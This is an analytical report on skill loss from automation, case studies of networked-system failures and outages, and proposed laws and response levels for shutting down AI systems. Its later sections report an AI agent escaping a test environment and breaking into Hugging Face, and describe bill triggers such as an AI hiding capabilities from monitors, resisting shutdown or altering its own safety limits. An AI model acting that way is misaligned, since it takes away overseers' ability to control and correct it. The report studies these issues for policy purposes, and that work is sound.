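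The model has little evidence behind it. To find the forgetting rate in each field, the researchers took one measured decline and used

β = −ln(1 − decline) / time.

The Polish doctors' detection rate fell by 21% in 12 weeks, which gives a loss rate of about 0.02 a week. Some loss rate would fit any decline perfectly, so a good fit is not evidence that the equation is right. The Norwegian results would have given a loss rate near zero for the experienced doctors. If the Polish loss rate continued for a year, doctors would lose almost two thirds of their ability, yet the Yokohama hospital found no decline in three years. Practice on days without AI could slow the loss, but then the rate would need to be estimated differently.

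Some of the figures don't measure forgetting. The Turkish students learned less than their classmates, but nobody showed that they had forgotten anything. For pilots, the researchers assume a 38% decline over 20 years and cite Casner and Schooler's *Thoughts in Flight* (2014). According to the Flight Safety Foundation, *Thoughts in Flight* examined what 18 pilots were thinking about during a simulated arrival in New York. It did not track their skills over 20 years.

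The largest test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds. The model fits 102 results from 15 countries closely, with only three adjustable values. But the researchers measure delegation by each country's internet adoption, which doesn't show how much mathematics teenagers leave to machines. The scores also end in 2022, before students had ChatGPT. More than half of the fall in the average score across wealthy countries came after 2018, in a period that included the pandemic school closures.

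Much of the close fit may also come from initial differences between countries. Finland scored far higher than Indonesia in 2003 despite much higher internet use, and the model's three shared values can't explain that gap. The model presumably has to start from each country's own score, which makes it easy to predict that Finland stays ahead.

Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis and accept that nobody has observed it. They propose two useful tests: whether skill drops suddenly as AI improves, and whether it fails to return when people stop using AI. The Norwegian study is a small version of the second test, and its doctors were about as good after using AI as before.

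### Does reserved practice work?

Regular practice helps people keep skills, but there is little evidence on how much they need. The Polish doctors already did almost half their examinations without AI, far more than the 20% that Park and colleagues simulate, and their detection rate still fell. If the fall was real, either they needed more practice or the problem was attention, which practice could not fix. Nobody appears to have randomly assigned experienced workers to do 10%, 20% or 40% of their work without AI and then tested them.

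The kind of practice may matter more than the amount. The US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when they are not busy. But the pilots in the 747 simulator had mostly kept their hand-flying skills, and had more trouble working out where they were and what to do next. They would need to practice navigating without the map display as well as flying by hand. The results for the tutor version of GPT-4 also suggest that the kind of practice matters, since its students used AI throughout their practice but still had to work out the answers.

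Setting aside some work for practice without machines can harm the people it is meant to protect, in hospitals as on roads. Suppose a hospital finds adenomas in 55% of patients when its doctors use AI and 51% when they don't, close to the American figures. If the doctors do 20% of examinations without AI, then in about eight of every 1,000 patients overall they will miss adenomas that they would have found with it.

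Suppose this practice completely prevents a six-point loss of skill, like the one in Poland. If the AI is unavailable for 1% of examinations, the practice saves fewer than one patient in 1,000 from a missed adenoma. The AI would have to be unavailable about 13% of the time, or 49 days a year, before the practice prevented as many misses as it caused. A hospital could avoid this trade-off by having doctors search recorded examinations without AI, or search each section of bowel themselves before turning the AI on. Both would take time, but every patient would still have the AI's help.

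For a pilot, however, a lot of practice might be justified even if the time without automation would be short, because losing the skill could cause a crash. Airlines also have good simulators, so pilots can make mistakes without risking passengers.

### Which skills are worth keeping

A speaker quoted by The Hospitalist says that machines have deskilled people in thousands of small ways and that society has mostly benefited, but worries that AI could also affect attention, creativity and reason.

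Most adults can safely lose the skill of long division. Pocket calculators are cheap and don't need a network, so no single fault can stop them all. Someone who needs long division can relearn it from a book in a few days, and few emergencies depend on doing it quickly. People still need enough number sense to notice when pressing the wrong key has made an answer ten times too large.

Park and colleagues argue that calculators are safe because their scope is narrow. They estimate that calculators take over about 1% of mental tasks, while AI could take over 80%. These are rough guesses, but the comparison is reasonable. People who stop doing long division still practise reasoning in other ways, but they may not if they give every difficult problem to an AI agent.

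A skill is more worth keeping if people would need it within minutes or hours of a failure, before they could relearn it. For example, a pilot may have to work out the aircraft's position as soon as the navigation equipment fails. Other skills matter because people need them to check the machine while it is working. The accountants remained responsible for their clients' figures, but they could not tell whether the software was wrong because they did not understand the calculations. A skill can also be worth learning as a step towards others, even if a machine does it better. A programmer who never debugs simple code will probably struggle with a complicated failure.

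The number of people who need each skill also varies. Every driver may need to read road signs, but a city can manage with a small team that can run its pumps by hand. As with any fallback, a skill is worth maintaining if it reduces the losses from stopping the machine by enough to justify the practice. That depends on whether the remaining experts could serve enough people and whether they are training anyone to replace them.

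## What happened when networked systems failed

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control-room computers of three electricity companies in western Ukraine. The companies had to find out without warning whether their staff could still run the power supply by hand.

### Crews restore Ukraine's power by hand

A 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid cut electricity to nearly 225,000 consumers, according to *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, from CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defence research centre in Estonia. The attackers had sent staff infected email attachments months earlier, then used stolen passwords to reach the control systems. Operators watched their mouse pointers move across the screen and open circuit breakers at one substation after another. The attackers also wiped computers, disabled the devices that carried commands to the substations and flooded a call centre with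 fake calls.

Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that operators recovered quickly by disconnecting the infected machines and switching to manual operation. The computers took far longer to repair, and crews were still working some breakers by hand months later. CCDCOE notes that the companies had to operate under constraints even after the power returned. When attackers cut power to part of Kyiv a year later, engineers restored it by hand in about an hour.

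Ukraine's substations still had manual controls, and the crews knew how to use them. But the attackers had only opened breakers, which the crews could close on site. If the attackers had destroyed large transformers, even skilled crews would have had nothing to switch back on. A grid with fewer staff per substation would also have taken longer to restore.

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees, had to work by hand for weeks after criminals encrypted its computers in March 2019. It refused to pay a ransom. Its smelters kept running with more manual control, but the division that shapes aluminium into parts fell to about half its normal output. A week later, most of that division was back to 70–80% of normal, but its building-products unit had almost stopped. Workers could still operate the presses, but the records of what each customer had ordered were on the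 encrypted computers. Employees who remembered working from paper orders helped the others. The attack cost the company about $70 million.

### Ireland's hospitals go back to paper

On 14 May 2021, criminals encrypted computers across the Health Service Executive (HSE), which provides Ireland's public health services. According to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review, an employee had opened an infected spreadsheet eight weeks earlier. Security software detected the attackers several times after that, but the HSE did not investigate.

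The HSE then switched off its whole network to stop the damage spreading, as Colonial Pipeline had done a week earlier. The shutdown also disabled systems that the criminals had not touched. Some hospitals' own computers were largely unharmed, and the hospitals' main problem was that the HSE had cut them off from the national systems, according to *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), a report by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General.

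Radiotherapy stopped at five centres, and the HSE arranged for private hospitals to treat urgent patients. The Stack reports that 31 of the country's 54 acute hospitals cancelled some services. Email and networked telephones failed, so staff used mobile phones, older analogue lines, fax machines and face-to-face meetings. X-ray machines still worked, but doctors could not look up a patient's earlier images or send new ones to another hospital.

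Staff recorded care on paper, which was slower and delayed admissions and discharges. Without on-screen prompts, they may also have left out some information. They later had to type the paper records into the computers, and the HSE told the auditor that some data was permanently lost.

PwC found that the parts of the HSE arguably best able to keep treating patients were those that still used paper records every day. This supports the argument that people should use a fallback regularly. But PwC took it as a sign of how much the HSE needed to modernise. Paper makes it hard for hospitals to share a patient's history, and the HSE would have that problem every day, whether or not it was under attack.

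Paper records also can't replace everything a hospital network does. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a systematic review, describes a hospital in Dax, France, that cancelled operations because staff could no longer verify that instruments were sterile. The review also collects social media posts from other hospitals about failed door locks, pagers and networked blood fridges. These posts are weak evidence of how often such failures happen, but they suggest what a fallback plan might miss.

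The HSE recovered slowly even though the criminals released a working decryption key six days after the attack without receiving any money. It had no list of which clinical systems to restore first. Technicians needed until mid-June to decrypt about 47% of the servers, and until 21 September to restore 1,075 of 1,087 applications. PwC thought restoring the data from backups would very probably have taken considerably longer.

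The attack cost the HSE €51 million in 2021. That figure excludes costs at hospitals run by voluntary organisations, which keep their own accounts, and the hours staff spent keeping paper records and copying them afterwards. Nobody knows how many patients the attack harmed. The HSE cancelled many appointments that spring because of Covid-19, and the auditor found it difficult to separate the effects of the two.

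### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found no single cause. The voltage on Spain's grid rose too high, and generators disconnected to avoid damage. Some of them had been helping to hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Losing them pushed the voltage higher, which caused more generators to disconnect.

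Generators producing about 2,000 megawatts disconnected in three steps within 20 seconds. Within another four seconds, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected too. Automatic systems cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid, but that measure is designed for power shortages and could not stop the voltage from rising.

Manual operation was one of the weak points. Grid operators can lower the voltage by connecting large coils called shunt reactors, but in Spain they did this by hand. At 12:32, about 58% of the coils' capacity was connected, and the operators had no time to connect the rest. This fits Bainbridge's view that failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response.

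People were essential to restarting the grid. Many power stations need electricity from outside before they can produce any, so engineers brought in power from France and Morocco within about half an hour. They also used black-start stations, which can start without outside power, to build small separate networks. They then joined these together. Some of the first attempts failed, according to Power Peak Digest. The transmission grid was fully back at 00:22 in Portugal and 04:00 in Spain.

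The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal cut internet and telephone connections and stopped transport (*'Multiple factors' caused 2025 Spain and Portugal blackout, says report*, 2026). Emergency crews helped about 35,000 passengers off trains in Spain. Mobile phone masts ran on batteries, so coverage got worse during the afternoon as these went flat. Most card terminals and cash machines stopped, and people could pay only if they already had cash and found an open shop. Hospitals ran on diesel generators and postponed routine work. Spain's main employers' organisation estimated the cost to the economy at €1.6 billion.

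Officials reported eight deaths, four of them from carbon monoxide or fire. Both are known dangers when households use generators, heaters or candles during a power cut, so these four people seem to have died because of their backup sources of power, heat or light.

The full number of deaths was probably higher. In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) used records from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died that week without a blackout. In Spain, about 167 more people than predicted died on the day of the blackout and the next two days (95% interval 28 to 300), many of them women aged 85 or over. They found no clear increase in Portugal.

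The estimate for Spain is uncertain, and over the whole week it falls to 72 extra deaths, with an interval from −202 to 319. It may fall because some very frail people died only a few days earlier than they otherwise would have, or because ordinary variation in the later days hides the effect. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimated 147 extra deaths in Spain over three days, with an interval that also includes zero. The weather was mild, and a blackout of the same length during a heatwave could have killed more people.

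### One fault in millions of machines

The Iberian grid failed because its parts were physically connected, but on 19 July 2024 computers in airlines, banks and hospitals around the world failed together because they ran the same security software, made by the American company CrowdStrike. An update made the software check 21 pieces of information when it had only 20. The software tried to read the missing one from a part of memory that it should not have used. Because the software runs at the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer, which usually crashed again whenever it restarted.

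CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had reached about 8.5 million computers. Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines. The update still caused enormous disruption because the companies that buy such software tend to run important services.

Withdrawing the update did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Technicians had to start many of them in a special mode and delete the faulty file one machine at a time. At 15 minutes per repair, a company with 10,000 such computers would need 2,500 hours of work, or more than two normal working weeks for a team of 25 technicians. Some companies also needed recovery keys to unlock encrypted disks, but had stored the keys on servers that had crashed too.

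*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* used scans of American hospitals' internet-facing systems to measure the outage's effect. It found disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. About 58% of the affected services recovered within six hours, but 8% were out for more than 48 hours. The scans can't show whether staff had a good fallback or whether any patients were harmed.

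Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its losses at $500 million, while its main rivals recovered much sooner. Delta had to repair the system that matches crews to flights, which then had a huge backlog of changes to process. The airline could not fall back on manual scheduling because dispatchers could not work out by hand where thousands of pilots and cabin crew were and which flights they could legally work on.

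Copies of a system can share a fault as well. In June 2017, the shipping company Maersk lost almost its entire network to NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from an update to Ukrainian accounting software. Maersk had about 150 servers that recorded who could log in to its network. Each held a copy of the others' data, but the company had no separate backup. The attack wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a local power cut had taken offline. Staff took bookings by hand and through private messaging apps, and handled about 80% of the usual volume. The company reinstalled 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers in ten days, and lost up to $300 million.

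The Amazon cloud outage of 20 October 2025 began when two automated programs that update the internet address of a database service in Virginia got out of step, and one deleted the address that the other had just put in place. Engineers corrected this by hand within about three hours, but other Amazon services that relied on the database did not recover until about 15 hours after the outage began. Banks, messaging apps and government websites also went down. Some owners of an internet-connected bed could not change its temperature or position, and the manufacturer soon added a way to control it from a phone without the internet.

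Machines can also fail together when they depend on the same people for help. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark light as a stop sign, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions successfully, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the small remote team fell behind, and cars stopped in the road, some of them at junctions. Waymo suspended the service until the next day.

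### When AI services fail

On 3 September 2026, three of the best-known AI services, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, failed within about an hour and a half of each other. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but that it was unusual for all three to go down at once. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* puts the first reports between 6:23 and 7:45 a.m. Pacific time and the last fix at 10:05. Users sent the tracking site Downdetector more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT, its most in over a year, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

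The three companies gave different explanations. SpaceX, which runs Grok, had an outage at a data centre in Memphis and apologised to the "compute partners" it affected. Anthropic, which had agreed in May to rent computing capacity from SpaceX, blamed an infrastructure problem. OpenAI blamed a routing error. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), no public information confirms a common cause.

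Some observers suggested that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT. Nobody has confirmed this, but it would be a serious weakness in a plan to switch suppliers. Suppose three services each have 100 users and room for 120. If two fail and half their users move to the third, it has to serve 200. A company that tests switching suppliers on an ordinary day would not discover this problem.

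Cursor, an AI programming tool, also had problems even though it uses models from several companies. It blamed the failures of Grok and Claude.

AI services now fail often. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reports that the leading ones had 51 days of major disruption in the United States in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Ookla, a company that measures internet performance, counts a day as a major disruption if users report more than ten times the normal number of problems. Because the count is based on complaints, it doesn't show how much work people lost.

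Heavy use of AI can also make other services less reliable. Orosz (2026) reports that GitHub, where programmers store and share code, struggled with the extra load from AI. Outside trackers put its availability at 90% one month and 86% the next. The second figure is equivalent to nearly three and a half hours of complete outage a day.

### How much work stops

Nobody appears to have measured how much work the September outage stopped. The best measurements of an outage's effects come from share trading, which exchanges record minute by minute. Three researchers at Singapore Management University (SMU) studied eight ChatGPT outages during trading hours in 2023. Chong reports in *Generative AI and the stock market* that American trading volume fell to about 10% below average, although another SMU article gives about 6%. The fall began about half an hour into an outage and was larger for companies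 that had just published news, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to understand the news rather than to place orders.

*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) reports a similar 5.6% fall in trading by private investors. Neither result shows how much anyone lost. An investor who waits two hours may make the same trade later, and some trades leave investors worse off.

In a small experiment, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users of AI language models in South Korea, six of them students, to stop using the models for four working days and keep a diary. The participants put off some tasks, abandoned others and accepted lower standards in their writing. They also underestimated how long work would take, and several were reluctant to ask colleagues for help because they did not want to be a burden. But they understood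 their work better and felt it was more their own.

One participant would not have joined in a week when she had a programming assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and so could not fall back on unaided work. The participants knew when the experiment would end, so they could save tasks for the fifth day. In a real outage of unknown length, people have to decide whether to wait or start work by hand, and may waste time if they guess wrong.

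Programmers have coped well when they lost only one AI service. Hua's *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) found that 297 developers kept up their output during a 19-day suspension of one model, but most had switched to another. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found that experienced programmers' overall output did not change systematically when Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, though programmers used AI for much less of their work in 2023 than they do now.

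### Why some services came back sooner

Service often resumed long before the computers were repaired if people could do the work by hand, but otherwise customers had to wait for the repair.

| Case | How people kept going | When service returned | When computers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Crews worked breakers by hand | Within about 6 hours | After months |
| Maersk, 2017 | Staff took bookings by hand | About 80% of volume during repairs | Mostly within 10 days |
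| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Manual control, paper orders | Smelters never stopped, other units took weeks | Over several months |
| Ireland, 2021 | Paper, mobile phones, fax | Gradually, over weeks and months | 99% of applications after 130 days |
| Delta, 2024 | No adequate substitute for crew scheduling | After about 5 days | At about the same time |
| Amazon cloud, 2025 | Little, without a second supplier | Within about 15 hours | At about the same time |

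The rows are hard to compare directly because the tasks and the failures differed. Closing a breaker is much simpler than scheduling an airline, and Delta and Amazon were recovering from software faults, while the other four had to restore computers that attackers had encrypted or wiped. The comparison within Ireland is the most informative about staff skills because every unit faced the same attack. Units used to paper seemed to cope best, but this finding rests on interviews and the reviewers' judgement, without any count of patients treated.

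Spare equipment affects how long people have to keep working by hand. The attackers in Ukraine had ruined the devices that linked control rooms to substations, and the companies could not control those substations remotely until they replaced the devices. Maersk's staff could buy laptops from local shops because other people had not already bought them.

A separate power supply keeps equipment running only until its battery or fuel runs out, and it also has to be out of an attacker's reach. In Ukraine, the attackers interfered with the backup power for some of the control rooms, so operators lost their own lights and computers while they were trying to restore electricity.

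There is less direct evidence about rehearsal. PwC thought the HSE's staff had learned from Covid-19 and earlier computer failures, and praised how quickly they improvised. But technicians could not work out by improvising which of more than a thousand applications doctors needed most. According to The Stack, the HSE had almost no written plans for recovering from such a widespread attack. A drill would probably have exposed that gap quickly. However, none of these cases provides a comparison between similar organisations that had and had not rehearsed, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

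### Help from places that still worked

All these services recovered with help from somewhere the failure had not reached. Spain could draw on the grids of France and Morocco, and Irish cancer patients could go to private hospitals. The HSE also had help from soldiers and foreign security experts, and it got a decryption key from the criminals. The internet still worked after the CrowdStrike update, so technicians could look up the repair on a phone. If every region or supplier had failed together, much of this help would not have been available.

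The failures were also short, or affected only part of a service for most of the time they lasted. Ireland's was the longest, at four months, but systems came back throughout that period. None resembled the three months of complete isolation that the Australian Signals Directorate asks operators to prepare for.

The harm from a shutdown does not grow in proportion to its length, because backup supplies run out. A hospital with enough diesel to run its generators for 72 hours would keep power through a 10-hour blackout, but would lose it for the last 28 hours of a 100-hour one unless someone delivered more fuel. Delivery trucks need fuel too, and filling stations need electricity to pump it. Water, food and medicines could also run short, each after a different delay.

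Some of the harm might lessen as people adapted. Ukraine's crews got used to running substations by hand, and one of the South Korean participants thought that after a year without AI, people would discuss their work with one another more. But staff who work double shifts for a week out of goodwill can't do so for a year, and a society could adapt only if it had enough food, water and power while people learned.

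## Whether governments could order an AI shutdown, and whether it would work

Ireland's health service and Colonial Pipeline both switched off their own networks, but a government that wanted to stop an AI system would usually have to make a private company do it. Politicians in the United States and Britain have proposed laws for that purpose. The proposals differ over who would receive the order and how much evidence the order would require. Most would do little for people who rely on the system.

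### The case for a legal power

A company that needs the revenue from an AI system may be slow to switch it off, and people with a clear right to intervene may give way. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* treats what happened to OpenAI's board as a warning. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Within five days it agreed to take him back, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Directors who tried to stop a profitable AI system could face similar pressure.

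A law could give the decision to an official who has no shares in the company. It could also make companies have a reliable way to stop thousands of servers ready before an emergency, since nobody could build one during it. A company that stopped its servers on a government order would have a better defense if customers sued.

Supporters can also argue that governments will act whether or not a suitable law exists. When the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two models, critics objected mainly to the lack of rules. Hendrix (2026), in *The Debate Over xAI's Expansion in Memphis, Two Years In*, reports that Alex Stamos of the AI security company Corridor complained that there was no written standard, no warning and no procedure for getting the models back. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports that the legal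 scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it.

### The case against

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects officials to misuse a shutdown power more often than they use it well. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he calls a government kill switch over any communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". He also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies only meet the government's standard instead of competing to be safer. He points out that American law does not govern Chinese systems, so the rules might hold back American companies without stopping anyone else.

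A similar US proposal, for an "internet kill switch", failed in 2010, partly because people feared that central control of the internet would threaten free speech and create a single point of failure. An attacker who gained access to the switch could also use it.

Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, is more concerned about ordinary uses of AI. On 16 September 2026 he blocked an attempt by Senator John Kennedy, also a Republican, to fast-track a bill requiring a kill switch in every advanced AI model sold in the country. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build one into the software that analyses prescriptions (News, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Kennedy's bill would have let the companies decide when to use the switch. This avoids the government misuse that Thierer fears, but it leaves the decision to the companies, which would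 lose the most from a shutdown.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an AI agent had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The draft that Lieu published is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, though Reason reports concerns that the bill was a hasty reaction to this one incident.

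The US Congress's draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. It would apply to companies that offer such a system, or a product containing one, to others and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would exempt purely personal, academic and non-commercial services. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

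Each company would have to be able to stop the model running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The department could order any of these steps if it determined, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that one of four things had happened outside testing:

- there was interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
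- the system did something its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least ten people or causing at least $100 million in damage
- the system hid a capability, an intention or an action from whatever monitors it or shuts it down
- the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The fourth trigger is very broad, and the bill sets no minimum level of harm. One of the bill's examples is a system that changes its safety restrictions without permission. An AI office assistant that turned off a spam filter to deliver an email might qualify, even if it did no damage. Officials could hardly justify shutting down the whole model for that, because the order would have to be proportionate.

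The triggers are also narrow because an incident must already have occurred, while the switch-off threshold would justify stopping a system on the probability of harm alone. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, comes closer to this threshold. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

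The Kill Switch Act lists gentler measures for a credible risk. A company might slow the system down, limit its computing power, disable one capability or suspend it. It might also move operations that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version. However, the department would only have to consider requiring companies to be able to do these things, just as it would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The bill itself doesn't require any company to move its users to a backup.

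A company that received an order would have to preserve the model and its records, tell users about the order as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then check. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would be treated as refused. A service could therefore be off for a week before anyone ruled on the company's objection. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court and no date on which an order expires.

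Fines would be up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company that earned $500 million a year from its AI would owe a year's revenue after 25 days. A company that earned $50 billion a year would owe $7.3 billion after a year, about 15% of its revenue. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order.

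According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it is unclear whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face incident. The agent was taking part in an internal OpenAI test and used a model the company had not released. The bill excludes "red-teaming", which it defines as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent that has broken into another company is no longer in a controlled environment. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define, and applies only to companies that offer the system to others, so OpenAI could plausibly have argued that the incident was not covered.

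By late October the bill had 12 cosponsors, two of them Republicans, according to PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which the bill would have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control the next Congress, and Lieu will have a place in the House leadership. But President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry and has encouraged it to police itself, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest in kill switches in both parties but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

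### Britain's proposals

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a shutdown power as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services. Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, supported the amendment, as did ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation. ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti, said Britain is not truly sovereign over AI if it can't "pull the plug" during a threat on its own soil, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

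Sobel would aim the order at data centres, whereas Lieu's bill is aimed at AI companies. The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let a minister direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems in it. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important network has been compromised, that an AI system has caused or contributed to this, and that the result is a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of severe, large-scale harm to life, large-scale disruption to essential services or serious damage to national security. The minister could therefore act before the catastrophe, but only after the network was compromised.

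Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment, set up secure communication channels with the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After an order, the minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and seek a debate. If ministers stepped in because an operator had broken the rules, or seemed about to, the operator could go to the High Court, which could cancel the measures or order compensation.

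The government had earlier resisted singling out AI. In February 2026, a minister told MPs that the bill was "technology-agnostic" and that the government dealt with AI risks mainly at the point of use, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*. In early September, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones took up the idea of a shutdown power in the House of Lords. He called it a "vital safety net" that could halt a runaway system before it damaged critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

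The government answered that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". That is true of AI as a whole, since many of the models people use in Britain run in other countries, but it is a weaker answer to Sobel's amendment, which would let ministers stop particular systems or buildings. Clement-Jones proposed his amendment for the bill's Grand Committee stage, when a single objection can defeat a change, so it could not pass there without the government's consent.

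The government has proposed its own, different power in the Lords. UK Parliament's *THIRD MARSHALLED LIST OF AMENDMENTS TO BE MOVED IN GRAND COMMITTEE* (2026) contains amendments that would let ministers order an essential service to stop using a supplier that could threaten national security, even if the supplier is abroad. Ministers could use this power to make a British water company disconnect from an American model, but not to switch off the model itself. They would have to give the company a reasonable period to take any steps the order required.

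On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office set out his plan to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham indicated that he wanted international principles before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter. Agreement on human control could make a shutdown law easier to pass, but principles alone would not oblige a data centre to obey a shutdown order.

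### California and the European Union

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to fully shut down any AI model that cost over $100 million to train. When shutting one down, they would have had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

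In September 2026 California issued an executive order. Such an order directs the state's own agencies, but it can't by itself put new duties on private developers, which SB 1047 would have done.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) gives the people who use a high-risk AI system the ability to stop it. Developers must design the system so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and safety equipment for water, gas and electricity supplies. The system must halt in a safe state, so one that controls a pump must not leave the pump running at a dangerous pressure.

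This lets a water company stop only its own system, but it can do so without waiting for a government. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it by up to 16 months. The Commission can separately make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model that poses a serious risk across the EU. That power is closer to the American proposal, although it is part of market regulation and not an emergency service.

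### Six levels of response

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, examines what American authorities could do if an AI system escaped its operator's control and the company running it did not stop it. It sets out six levels of response, ending with the least precise and most costly.

| Level | Response | Who would carry it out |
|---|---|---|
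| 1 | Detect and monitor the problem | Developer or the company using the system |
| 2 | Disconnect the system voluntarily and cancel its access to accounts | Developer or cloud provider |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer |
| 4 | Shut down the building | Data-centre operator |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet and network companies, and the data centre |
| 6 | Cut off electricity from the grid | Electricity company, grid operator or government |

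Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. At level 4, a court could order an unwilling data-centre operator to act, but that takes time. Level 5 would involve many private companies, and the legal powers to compel them are unsuitable, untested or both. The researchers consider the courts the realistic route if companies refuse to act, and see cutting the power as a weak fallback.

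The law matters most in cases of moderate danger, because officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in an extreme emergency. Colgan and colleagues imagine a moderate case in which a mid-sized company licenses a frontier model, adapts it and runs it on rented equipment in a shared data centre. The licence gives the original developer no control over the adapted system or the equipment. If the company can't or won't act, nobody at the first three levels can stop the system.

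The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not solve this problem. The mid-sized company would fall outside the law if it earned less than $500 million from the system. The developer might be covered but could not stop the adapted version, and a landlord that only rented out space and power would not be covered. Sobel's amendment suits this case better, because a minister could send the order straight to the data centre.

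Cutting off a data centre's grid power would not stop it immediately, because data centres have their own backup power. It kept them running in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid. A data centre with enough fuel for 48 hours could run for that long after officials cut its grid power, or longer if fuel lorries kept coming. To stop it sooner, officials would have to make the operator turn off the generators, but an operator willing to do that would probably have shut down the computers when first asked.

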